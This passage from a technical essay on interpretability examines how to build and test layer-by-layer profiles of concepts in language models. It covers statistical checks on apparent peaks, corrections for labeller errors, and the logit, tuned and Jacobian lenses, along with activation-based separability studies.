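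The figure of 618 is surprisingly high. It is 86 per cent of the total, whereas Millidge and Black reported that 70 to 80 per cent of directions were interpretable at each rank. It is also hard to reconcile with a curve that starts below 50 per cent. Perhaps the hackathon team counted every list that GPT-3 had labelled, including those that later failed the checking prompt.

### How uneven a flat profile looks

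A peak in the agent profile would be interesting only if a flat profile seldom produced one like it. Suppose each of the 720 directions had the same chance of being an agent direction, 78/720 or 10.8 per cent. A layer would then have 3.25 agent directions on average, with a standard deviation of

√(30 × 0.108 × 0.892) ≈ 1.7

About three-quarters of layers would have between two and five. The table gives the chances of larger counts, treating the layers as independent.

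| Agent directions in a layer | Chance in one given layer | Chance in at least one of 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 3.8% | 60% |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | 26% |
| 9 or more | 0.4% | 8% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 2% |

A flat profile contains at least one layer with seven agent directions more often than not, even though such a layer has more than twice the average and would look like a peak on a plot. A layer would need ten agent directions, a third of its total, to be convincing on its own. A layer with none would not be good evidence either, since a flat profile has about an even chance of containing one.

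These figures apply to peaks noticed after looking at the plot. A peak predicted beforehand can be smaller and still count as evidence. If earlier work had suggested layers 15 to 20, a flat profile would put an average of 19.5 of the 78 agent directions in those six layers, and 27 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. A count of 27 is 1.4 times the average, whereas a single layer chosen after the fact needs about three times the average.

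Adding up (count − 3.25)²/2.9 over the 24 layers also tests the whole curve at once. For a flat profile, the total averages about 23 and exceeds 35 about 5 per cent of the time. The test can detect unevenness spread over many layers, but it doesn't identify which layers are responsible.

Even a clear rise in agent directions with depth might have nothing to do with agents. Suppose agent directions made up 12.6 per cent of interpretable directions at every depth, while the share of all directions that were interpretable rose from 45 to 85 per cent. The average count of agent directions would then rise from 1.7 to 3.2 per layer. A profile of almost any other concept would rise in the same way.

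### Correcting the counts for labelling errors

Nobody measured GPT-4's error rates on the agent task, but we can work out how much they would matter. With a reported share q, a false-positive rate f and a miss rate m, the earlier equation for labelling errors gives a true share of

p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model grades answers. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly accepted 10 per cent of non-agent lists and detected 80 per cent of agent lists. With q = 78/720, the true share would be (0.108 − 0.100)/0.70, or 1.2 per cent, which is about 9 directions in the whole model. Of the 78 directions GPT-4 labelled as agent directions, about 7 would be correct and 71 would be mistakes. The plot by layer would then mostly show where GPT-4 makes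 mistakes.

The report is inconsistent about how many lists GPT-4 judged. It gives 720 queries but also states that the team considered only the 618 interpretable directions. The next table shows the true share for each count, assuming GPT-4 detected 80 per cent of agent lists.

| Assumed false-positive rate | True share if GPT-4 judged 720 lists | True share if GPT-4 judged 618 lists |
|---|---|---|
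| 0% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

The 10 per cent rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be much lower. But the table shows that the reported 78 directions are compatible with anywhere from about 9 to almost 100 agent directions.

Checking a modest number of lists by hand would leave the true share uncertain. Suppose someone checked 100 lists with agents and 100 without, and found exactly the error rates of the 10 per cent example. For 720 lists, Lee and colleagues' formula for a 95 per cent interval would put the true share between 0 and 9 per cent. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so further checking should concentrate on lists without agents. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a small pilot sample and then assigning the remaining checks to whichever kind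 of list would narrow the interval most.

Correcting every layer in a profile with the same pair of error rates can make the profile less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the equivalent problem when a language model grades the answers of two other models. It summarises the grader's quality as J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. On those questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher, with high confidence.

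The same thing could happen with two layers if, for example, the concept were more common in layer 3 but the labeller accepted more lists of both kinds in layer 20.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 12% | 8% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 5% |
| Reported share | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| Share after correcting with average error rates | 7.6% | 11.6% |

The reported shares put the peak in the wrong layer, and the correction widens the gap between the layers from 2.8 points to 4.0. The correction divides every difference between layers by J, so it magnifies errors of this kind more when the labeller is worse. If there are too few hand-checked lists to estimate error rates for every layer, a reasonable compromise is to estimate them separately for early, middle and late groups of layers, and to pool the groups only if their rates are similar.

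### A checklist for publishing a profile

A profile involves many comparisons, which makes false positives likely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and, having deliberately left out the usual correction for testing many regions at once, found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Using the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, it tests whether each principal component in each layer correlates with whether the review is positive. Several components pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove such results, but the paper also warns of effects that are much larger than chance would allow and yet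 no larger than in a random network. Only a comparison with random networks would expose those.

A published profile should include the following.

- *Counts and settings.* For each layer, give the number of directions kept, the number interpretable and the number with the concept, so that readers can calculate any of the shares themselves. Name the matrix, which side of it the directions come from, and how the weights were prepared. Include the software and hardware too, because results from tools such as TransformerLens can vary between devices.
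- *An interval for every point.* With 30 directions per layer, a count of 3 has a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 26 per cent by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small counts. A count of 7 has an interval of 12 to 41 per cent. The two overlap considerably. These intervals cover only chance variation in the counts, and labelling errors add to them.
- *A correction for the number of layers.* If we test 24 layers separately at the 5 per cent level, a flat profile has a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one false peak. The simplest correction is to divide 5 per cent by 24 and require a probability below 0.2 per cent in any one layer. Another is to shuffle the labels among all the layers thousands of times and record the highest count each time. The real peak should exceed the highest count in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles.
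- *Random controls for each layer.* Lists from plain random matrices have no connection with any layer, so they can only give one overall false-positive rate. Applying each layer's normalisation weights to the random matrix makes the control specific to that layer. Cui and colleagues matched their controls separately for each model, depth and type of matrix, comparing 12 directions with 192 random ones each time. In the eight models for which they give the main results, the real directions had more extreme token scores. The average difference in excess kurtosis, a measure of how far a few scores stand out from the rest, was 2.55, with an interval of 1.63 to 3.57. However, a few extreme scores don't show that the tokens share a meaning, so a profile of concepts also needs controls that go through the labeller.
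- *A baseline without the concept.* The interpretable share is the easiest baseline to add, and dividing the concept share by it removes any rise that comes only from readability. For SVD tracing, a better baseline comes from a hundred or so sets of unrelated words, equal in number and frequency to the query words. Plotting the range that covers 90 per cent of these sets in each layer shows how high the curve goes for no particular concept. If the curve for legal words stays inside that range in layers 15 to 20, the profile gives no reason to associate those layers with law.

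## Why vocabulary readouts favour late layers

In the GPT-2 profiles, the share of interpretable directions roughly doubles between the early layers and the late ones. One explanation is that later layers handle more meaning. Early layers might mostly join word fragments and sort out grammar, so few of their directions would represent anything a reader could name. The other explanation is that training fits the unembedding to the residual stream after the last layer, so it may translate directions from earlier layers badly even when they have a clear meaning.

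The raw profile can't choose between these explanations, because it shows only a product:

share that looks interpretable = share with a meaning × chance that the readout reveals it

An early layer could score 45 per cent because 45 per cent of its directions have a meaning and the readout reveals all of them, or because 90 per cent have a meaning and the readout reveals half. More careful labelling would not show which is true, because the labeller sees only the readout.

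The two explanations predict different results for other measurements. If early layers handle less meaning, their readouts could still be accurate. In that case, adding an early direction to the stream would raise the scores of the listed tokens, even though they have no common theme, and a better dictionary would reveal few new themes. If the dictionary is inaccurate, adding the direction would raise the scores of other tokens, and a better dictionary would flatten the profile. Both explanations could be partly true.

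### Evidence from GPT-2's two ends

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to score tokens at the output, as Dar and colleagues note. The stream entering layer 0 consists of rows of this matrix plus information about position. For directions that read the stream, the matrix should therefore give good translations into tokens in the first layer and near the last, and worse ones in between. Poor translation alone would make the MLP-in profile U-shaped. The hand-labelled profile for GPT-2 medium instead rises almost without interruption, which suggests that poor translation isn't the full explanation. The test is imperfect because the attention block in layer 0 has already added to the stream before MLP-in reads it.

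Molina found a similar rise in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. He decomposed the OV matrices in layers 0, 5 and 11, reading the input directions with token vectors passed through the layer's own normalisation and the output directions with the original token vectors. No heads in layer 0 showed an interpretable pattern, compared with one in layer 5 and nine in layer 11. The layer 5 head had terms from politics and chemistry. In one layer 11 head, most terms concerned jobs and industries, pairing "Dairy" with "USDA" and "trading" with "Sales". Other heads dealt with place names, gendered words or people's names, but some dealt with punctuation or word endings, so "interpretable" covers more than concepts here.

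The dictionary probably doesn't explain the result for layer 0, at least on the input side, because the heads there read token vectors. Either those heads have few nameable functions or SVD mixes the functions together. But the evidence is weak because it comes from three layers and one reader, with no stated threshold for calling a head interpretable and no random matrices for comparison.

Molina also tested the heads on the 100 most common English nouns. For "time", "life" and "world", most heads in layer 0 returned the word itself, often with different capitalisation. But Molina added each head's output to the original word vector before looking up the nearest tokens, so a head that wrote almost nothing would also return the original word. The result may therefore not show readable behaviour in these heads, whose singular directions showed no pattern.

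The test on the QK matrices avoids that problem because it adds nothing back. In layer 0, some heads matched each noun with itself. Another matched "time" with "Show", "bed" and "Movie", which can come before it in words like "Showtime". Molina found no meaningful pattern in the deeper layers. So on this test the early layers were the readable ones, as we would expect from a dictionary that fits the input.

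Early readouts can also contain information that a person reading a short list would miss. Dar and colleagues compared copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. They converted each layer's weight vectors into vocabulary scores, correlated the scores between two copies, and looked for the best pairing of layers. Layers tended to pair with the same layer in the other copy, whereas without the conversion the pairing looked random. The scores must therefore reflect something reproducible about each layer, though it could be word frequency or spelling rather than a theme.

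### Steering along a direction

The vocabulary readout of an early direction leaves out most of what the model does with that direction. Suppose we add a small multiple of a direction u to the stream after some layer. This addition reaches the unembedding directly, but it also changes what later layers write to the stream. To a first approximation, the total change at the end is the same multiple of Ju, where the matrix J combines the direct path with the later layers' responses. The vocabulary readout W_U u includes only the direct path. In GPT-2 medium, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23, the readout omits the responses of 20 layers for a direction written by layer 3, and of three layers for one written by layer 20.

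In an invented example with two dimensions, the token "ment" has the row (1, 0) in the unembedding and "court" has the row (0, 1). An early layer writes u = (1, 0), so the readout lists "ment". When it receives u, a later layer writes (0, 3). The total change is (1, 3), so the model's score for "court" rises three times as much as its score for "ment".

Manvi and Tajreen measured how closely readouts and effects agree in Gemma-2-2B. They scaled each direction to length 2, added it to the stream, and averaged the change in token scores at the end of up to eight short texts. They computed the rank correlation between these averages and the direction's readout. A correlation of 1 means both rank the vocabulary in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The table gives the range of layer averages in each group of layers.

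| Layers | MLP-out | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.91 for MLP-out in layer 25 is close to guaranteed, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. That layer's attention output still has a feed-forward block after it, which may be why its correlation is lower.

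The values near zero in the first six layers show that the readout of an early MLP-out direction gives almost no information about which tokens the direction promotes. A readout of legal words is therefore poor evidence that the layer makes legal words more likely, and a direction with a meaningless readout could still promote tokens that share a theme.

The curve is uneven between the first and last layers. MLP-out scores higher in some of layers 9 to 12 than in any of layers 13 to 17. The attention output reaches 0.53 in one of the first six layers and barely exceeds that before the last layer. No simple correction for distance from the output would fit both matrices.

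Even a correlation of 0.5 is low for labelling. If readout scores and steering effects both follow bell curves, a token four standard deviations above average in the readout will on average be only two above in steering effect. About 5,800 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would exceed that level, so the 15 tokens in a readout could easily differ from the 15 that the direction promotes most.

These directions came from tiles of each matrix, and directions from an SVD of the whole matrix might give different values. The fixed length of 2 may also disturb some layers more than others. The test measures only the effect on the next token, so it would miss a direction whose effect comes later in the text.

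### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers had already met this problem when reading activations. In 2020 an author writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer:

logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

Applying the unembedding matrix to a layer's hidden state gives every token a score, as if the model had stopped at that layer. In GPT-2, these predictions approach the final output fairly steadily from layer to layer. The vocabulary readout applies the same matrix to a weight direction.

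The logit lens works less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. The lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models compared in the paper differed by 0.0068 bits.

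Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's failures to two causes. First, later layers may add a similar vector to the residual stream for every text, and the lens leaves that vector out. Second, the stream's coordinates drift, so the same information can lie along different directions at different depths. They found that the covariance of activations in Pythia-12B changed gradually with depth, apart from a jump where two unusually large dimensions appeared. In many models, the covariance changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the unembedding fits.

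The tuned lens corrects for both causes with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = W_U norm(Ah + b)

Training adjusts only A and b, with the model's weights fixed, until the result matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested. To check that the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the activations at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. The directions that mattered most to the lens also mattered most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

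The late-layer advantage remained with the tuned lens. One experiment on Pythia-160M replaced part of an activation with the same part from another text, then compared how each lens's prediction and the model's output changed. The tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens at all depths, but both agreed more in later layers.

Work from 2026 still treats early and middle layers as difficult to read. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) says the logit lens's failure in middle layers is well documented. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses the logit lens only in the last ten layers. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

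A list of individual tokens can also hide what they have in common, because synonyms and translations have separate rows in the unembedding. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by explaining scores through features that many rows share, and reports how much those features leave unexplained. This could make a direction easier to label, but the method starts from whatever vector a lens supplies, so it doesn't correct an early layer's coordinates.

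### The Jacobian lens

A newer method estimates the matrix J from the steering example. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer they compute how a small change in the stream at one token changes the final stream at that token and every later one. They average these derivatives over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer, and then read an activation as

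Jacobian lens(h) = W_U norm(Jh)

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J leaves every vector unchanged. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results at some earlier layers where the logit lens does not. The logit lens's unreadable results at those layers are therefore at least partly due to its poor translation of activations into vocabulary.

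Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens less useful for this purpose because it tends to display answers the model has not yet computed. This happens because its training rewards any pattern that predicts the final output. The Jacobian lens instead measures the effect of changing an activation.

In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens gives noisy lists. The lens may fail at these depths, or the early stream may hold no content that a linear readout could map to words. Gurnee and colleagues consider both explanations, which closely match the two for the rising profile.

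Researchers looked for a change across the model's layers that they could measure without the Jacobian lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay between the activations for the two unblended names. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's. The Jacobian lens begins to give coherent readouts at about the same depth.

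This supports the view that the model's processing changes there, but it doesn't show that earlier layers lack concepts. In the first layers, the lens ranked neither country highly, even when the input was a single unblended name. The stream at that position contains the name's own token vector, so a low ranking doesn't mean the information is missing.

Even in later layers, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a small set of its token directions never accounts for more than 10 per cent of an activation's variance. A corrected readout with a clear word list may therefore still describe only a small part of a direction.

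### Reading input directions with the input embedding

For directions that read from the residual stream, the simplest correction is to use the input embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Dar and colleagues justify this by treating each input direction as a detector. We can find out what it detects by giving it every token's vector and seeing which tokens produce the largest response.

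The procedure has three steps:

1. Fold the layer's normalisation weights into MLP-in or the OV matrix and compute the SVD.
2. Multiply each input direction by the input embedding, and list the tokens at both ends.
3. Label these lists alongside the usual readouts, without showing the labeller which is which.

This requires one matrix multiplication per layer and no text. In GPT-2 it changes nothing, because the input embedding and the unembedding are the same matrix. It can help in models that keep the two separate, such as Pythia. The remaining bias favours the first layers, since the residual stream moves away from the input vectors as attention adds context. Both matrices may work poorly for the middle layers.

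The method is also unsuitable for MLP-out, because neither set of its directions reads from the stream.

### Translating directions before the readout

A layer's translation matrix can correct the readout of an output direction. With the tuned lens, the readout becomes W_U Au, without the vector b, because b contributes the same amount whether or not the layer writes u. With the Jacobian lens, the readout becomes W_U Ju. In the two-dimensional example, Ju is (1, 3), so "court" correctly ranks first.

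An input direction needs a different translation. A detector v responds to a vector h by the amount v·h. If the translation turns h into Ah, the translated detector must give the same response to Ah, so it has to be

A⁻ᵀv

An input direction v must be multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose, while an output direction is multiplied by A. For example, if A = diag(2, 0.5), the input direction (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), and the output direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). Using A for both would reverse which coordinate of the input direction matters more. The inverse also magnifies any direction that A nearly erases, so the result may be unreliable in early layers.

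Computing a profile involves taking the directions that the SVD has already produced, applying the translation for the point where the layer writes, and labelling them again. The directions must come from the original matrix, because a new SVD after the translation would change them and the two profiles would no longer be comparable.

Belrose and colleagues can train a tuned lens for every layer in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs, and they have released trained lenses for common models. A Jacobian takes more computation, and computing it in full for GPT-2 medium requires 1,024 backward passes per prompt, or about a million for 1,000 prompts. For 960 selected directions, adding each one to the stream in turn and recording the average change in token scores would take less computation, with 96,000 forward passes for 100 texts.

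Translation introduces its own bias, because it attributes the work of later layers to an earlier one. If layer 3 writes a direction for the suffix "-ment" and layer 10 turns it into a prediction of legal words, the corrected readout labels layer 3 as legal. That label would describe the direction's eventual effect on the output rather than what layer 3 represents.

Early layers also need their own random controls. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in early layers, the Jacobian lens's token directions occupy only a small part of the space. Many unrelated directions could then receive similar word lists after translation. If random directions in layer 3 produce the same theme as the layer's singular directions, the theme comes from the translation matrix.

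### Labelling by the texts that activate a direction

Another option is to do without a dictionary and look at the texts on which the layer uses a direction most. For a matrix W with input x, the amount that it writes along an output direction u is

u·(Wx) = s(v·x)

so one number per token covers both sides of the term. For MLP-out, x is the vector of neuron activations. The researcher runs the model on a large collection of text, records this number for every direction, and keeps the 20 passages with the highest values and the 20 with the lowest. A labeller then reads the passages with the relevant token marked. A fair test of the label is whether someone can use it to predict which new passages will activate the direction.

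Reading takes most of the time. Twenty passages of 30 words take about 2.4 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so doing this for both ends of 960 directions would take about 77 hours. Labelling the same number of token lists took six hours. A language model can do the reading, but someone then has to check it for errors at each depth.

This method can find an early direction that responds to adverbs or to the second half of a split word, even if the unembedding maps it to a meaningless list of tokens. However, the labels depend on the text used, and a collection with few court judgments may contain no passage that strongly activates a legal direction. The passages with the most extreme activations may also misrepresent what the direction does at ordinary strength.

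Labelling directions from texts may also put late layers at a disadvantage. A late direction often helps to choose the next word, and the passages that come before that word may have little in common. A direction that promotes "court" could be active after "the supreme", "a tennis" and "took him to". Showing the labeller the word that follows each passage and keeping the vocabulary readout next to the texts both help. If legal directions peak in layers 15 to 20 with both text-based and vocabulary-based labels, the unembedding's bias towards late layers is unlikely to explain the peak.

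## Layer profiles made from activations

A layer profile can be made from activations instead of weights. A researcher records the residual stream after one layer for many tokens, applies SVD to the resulting matrix and repeats this for every layer. This method needs no vocabulary readout, because the researcher decides in advance which texts contain the concept. Its main weakness is that the stream after layer 20, for example, still contains most of what the earlier layers added.

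### Measuring a concept's share of the leading directions

Let h₁ to h_N be the residual stream vectors of N tokens after one layer, and let X be the matrix whose rows are these vectors minus their average. In the SVD of X, each input direction v is a direction in the residual stream, and s²/N is the variance of the activations along v, where s is the singular value for v. Without the subtraction, the average vector would dominate. For example, if it has length 50 and the activations have a standard deviation of about 5 along any one direction, s²/N would be about 2,525 for the average vector's direction and about 25 for every other singular direction.

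The concept's contrast is the difference between two averages:

δ = (average h for texts with the concept) − (average h for texts without it)

The share of this contrast that lies in the K leading directions takes the same form as in SVD tracing, with δ in place of the query:

P = ((v₁·δ)² + … + (v_K·δ)²)/|δ|²

The share doesn't depend on the length of δ, so a tiny contrast can score 100 per cent, and a profile needs a second curve for size. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, a single-author preprint without peer review, divides the contrast by the spread within each group:

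S = |δ|/√((T_A + T_B)/2)

T_A is the variance among texts with the concept, summed over all coordinates, and T_B is the same for texts without it. In practice, the separation S is never quite zero. Even if the two groups don't really differ, S is about √(2/n) with n independent texts in each group, or 0.09 for the 250 pairs of texts per concept that Henry used.

### One layer writes and later layers carry

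The next table describes an invented six-layer model run on a set of texts, half of them legal. MLP-out in layer 2 adds a vector of length 4 along a direction c when the text is legal. No other layer adds or removes anything along c.

| Layer | Share of MLP-out's squared singular values along c | Length of the contrast in the stream | Spread within each group | Separation S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
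| 1 | 0% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0% | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0% | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0% | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0% | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The weight profile is nonzero only at layer 2. The contrast in the stream rises to 4 at layer 2 and keeps that value to the end, because no later layer removes it. The separation peaks at layer 5, which removes unrelated variation but writes nothing about law. The weights give evidence about where a concept is written and the activations about where it can be decoded. These are two of the four senses of "stored", so the curves can differ without any of them being wrong.

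The share P can jump in the same way. If half the texts are legal, the contrast adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4 to the variance along c. Suppose two unrelated directions have variances of 9 and 6 after layer 4. Then c ranks third, so the top two directions contain none of the contrast. If layer 5 reduces those variances to 2 and 1, c becomes the leading direction and the share rises from 0 to 100 per cent, even though the legal texts are no further from the others than before.

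Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate writing from carrying by averaging each block's output instead of the stream:

δ after a layer = δ before it + contrast in the attention output + contrast in the MLP output

In the example, the contrast in the MLP output is 4 at layer 2 and zero elsewhere. As a related step, Henry suggests applying principal component analysis to the differences between consecutive layers.

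Attention complicates the comparison because it moves information between tokens. Suppose layer 2 writes c at the word "plaintiff" and a head in layer 4 copies it to the last token of the prompt. A profile made from last tokens would show the contrast first appearing at layer 4, even though MLP-out has no legal direction there. The head's OV matrix should have a legal direction on both its input and output sides.

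A layer can also rewrite the contrast while the curve stays flat. If layer 3 added a second contrast of length 3 at right angles to c, the total length would become √(4² + 3²) = 5 and its cosine with the old contrast would be 0.8. Henry tracks this cosine from layer to layer. In 34 cases where the separation curve had more than one peak, the contrast directions at the shallow and deep peaks had average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The concept was readable at both depths, but mostly along different directions. Henry also reports that in the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, a concept's direction persists after the layers that form it, much as in the invented example.

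### Texts, tokens and very large coordinates

The mix of texts affects the order of the singular directions. If a fraction p of the texts contains the concept, the contrast adds p(1 − p)|δ|² to the variance along its direction. With |δ| = 4, the added variance is 4 when half the texts are legal but only 0.16 when one in a hundred is. A legal direction that ranks first in a balanced collection could therefore drop out of the top 40 in ordinary web text, with no change to the model.

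The two groups of texts can also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares abstracts from six scientific fields, partly because abstracts have a consistent length and structure. But its mathematics abstracts average 161 tokens and its biology abstracts 246, so some of the difference between the two fields' last-token activations may reflect length.

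They checked whether a few technical words explained the separation between fields by masking words that are rare in general English. At the final layers of two models, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable once the masking threshold reached 10 per cent. Other pairs of fields remained well separated until the threshold reached 50 to 60 per cent. Rare vocabulary therefore can't explain most of the separation, but style still could.

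In another test, Saglam and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without a 15-token instruction to reason step by step. The two sets separated even more readily than scientific fields did. A fixed phrase that appears in only one group is enough to produce a strong profile, so a set of legal texts that all begin with a case number might yield a profile of case numbers.

Henry used texts written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also checked four models using pairs from 14 text generators. The depth of a concept's peak moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points, or between four and five layers in a 48-layer model. Human raters also found that the pairs for "moral valence" mostly contrasted good with bad, when they should have contrasted moral content with neutral content. A profile built from these pairs therefore locates the difference between good and bad.

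Token position matters because each token in these models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Both studies used the last token of each text, whose activation can draw on the whole text but is also used to predict what comes next. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Henry cites, found that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the formatting after it. A profile from either position alone would miss one of the two. Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose a position, but dilutes a concept that appears at only a few of them.

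A few coordinates in the residual stream can be far larger than the rest, like the two that appear partway through Pythia-12B. Suppose 1,023 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 9,000. That coordinate holds 90 per cent of the total variance, so the leading singular direction points almost exactly along it. It also raises the spread in the formula for S from 32 to 100, which cuts S to about a third for the same contrast. If the coordinate is large only in the middle layers, the separation curve will dip there for every concept. Repeating the calculation without the few largest coordinates shows whether they affected the curve.

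### Where the published curves peak

Saglam and colleagues tested 11 models, using up to 20,000 abstracts per field. At every layer they fitted a plane to separate each of the 15 pairs of fields. The table lists the layer where the fields were most separable for five of the models, counting layers from 1.

| Model | Most separable layer | Average accuracy there | Pairs separated perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
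| Mistral Small 3 | 38–40 of 40 | 100% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 100% | 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 of 26 | 99.7% | 13 |
| GPT-2 XL | 47 of 48 | 98.7% | 8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 of 24 | 97.5% | 0 |

The number of perfect pairs exaggerates the gap between models, because a single misplaced abstract among 40,000 is enough to make a pair fail. Wider models also have an easier task, because in d dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any d + 1 points however they are labeled. The study left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason.

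In all 11 models, separability was highest at or close to the last layer. A stream that keeps what it receives and gains a little from each layer would give the same curve, so this result doesn't mean that the last layers write most of the information about a text's subject.

In the Gemma and Mistral models, the curves also zigzag from layer to layer. Saglam and colleagues suggest that Gemma's dips come from layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens. But that window is 4,096 tokens long in Gemma 2, and they cut every abstract at 750 tokens, so those layers could attend to the whole text. For Mistral, they suggest the cause is a design in which several attention queries share one key and value, but Llama 3.1 uses it too. They acknowledge that their evidence can't establish the cause.

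Henry's peaks for GPT-2 XL are more spread out. Negation peaks at layer 13, five other concepts peak between layers 21 and 25, and credibility peaks at layer 45. These positions are fragile. The first version of the preprint, from May 2026, put credibility at layer 29. The August version, which used a rebuilt dataset, moved it to layer 45, although the peak's height changed only from 1.05 to 1.17.

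Henry goes beyond single peaks by cutting each separation curve at its low points and calling each piece a "concept allocation zone", or CAZ. A concept has 2.2 zones per model on average. The zones cover all layers by construction, so we learn little about where a concept is from the fact that it has a zone. The only zone for causation in GPT-2 XL, for example, spans all 48 layers. A score ranks the zones by the height and width of their peaks and by the share of total variance along the leading singular direction. That share needn't involve the concept. In the example with one very large coordinate, it would be 90 per cent whatever the texts were about.

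Concepts appear in a much more consistent order across models when their depth is set by peak height rather than zone score. Over 29 models, the median rank correlation with the average order is 0.43 when a concept's depth is taken from its tallest peak and 0.05 when it is taken from its highest-scoring zone. The August version uses the zone score and reports the prediction of a consistent order as unsupported. It confirms none of the seven predictions that Henry published before the analysis, and it withdraws several claims from the first version.

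### Concepts outside the leading directions

Keeping only the leading directions of X works if the concept produces much of the variance. Saglam and colleagues applied SVD to the activations for each field separately and found that under 10 per cent of the directions often accounted for nearly all of the variance. But the weaker directions also carried information. When the researchers read the physics abstracts at the extremes of some of them, they found the vocabulary of subfields such as condensed matter and particle physics.

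The concentration of variance also changes with depth, peaking in the early and final layers of the GPT and Gemma models and in the middle layers of the Llama models. A fixed K of 40 would therefore cover more of the variance in some layers than in others.

In the unreviewed preprint *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) argue that models tend to place concepts in "low-variance" directions. They measure variance in the unembedding, not in the activations. They average wwᵀ over the unembedding rows w of one language's tokens and take the eigenvectors of the result, which are the singular directions of that part of the unembedding. A direction has high variance if moving along it changes token scores a lot.

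They extracted 27 concepts from word pairs such as male and female terms, or countries and their capitals. For each concept, they averaged the difference between the two words' activations in the final layer. They then plotted the cumulative share of the concept's squared length against the cumulative share of variance, taking the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance. Their score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal. It is negative when the concept lies mostly in low-variance directions.

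The activation contrasts scored below zero in all 17 models, averaging −0.28. Contrasts between the same kinds of words in the unembedding scored above zero in the four models tested.

| Model | Concept contrasts in activations | Concept contrasts in the unembedding | Random token pairs in the unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.356 | +0.046 | −0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | +0.103 | −0.124 |
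| Gemma-2-2B | −0.389 | +0.073 | −0.117 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | +0.056 | −0.071 |

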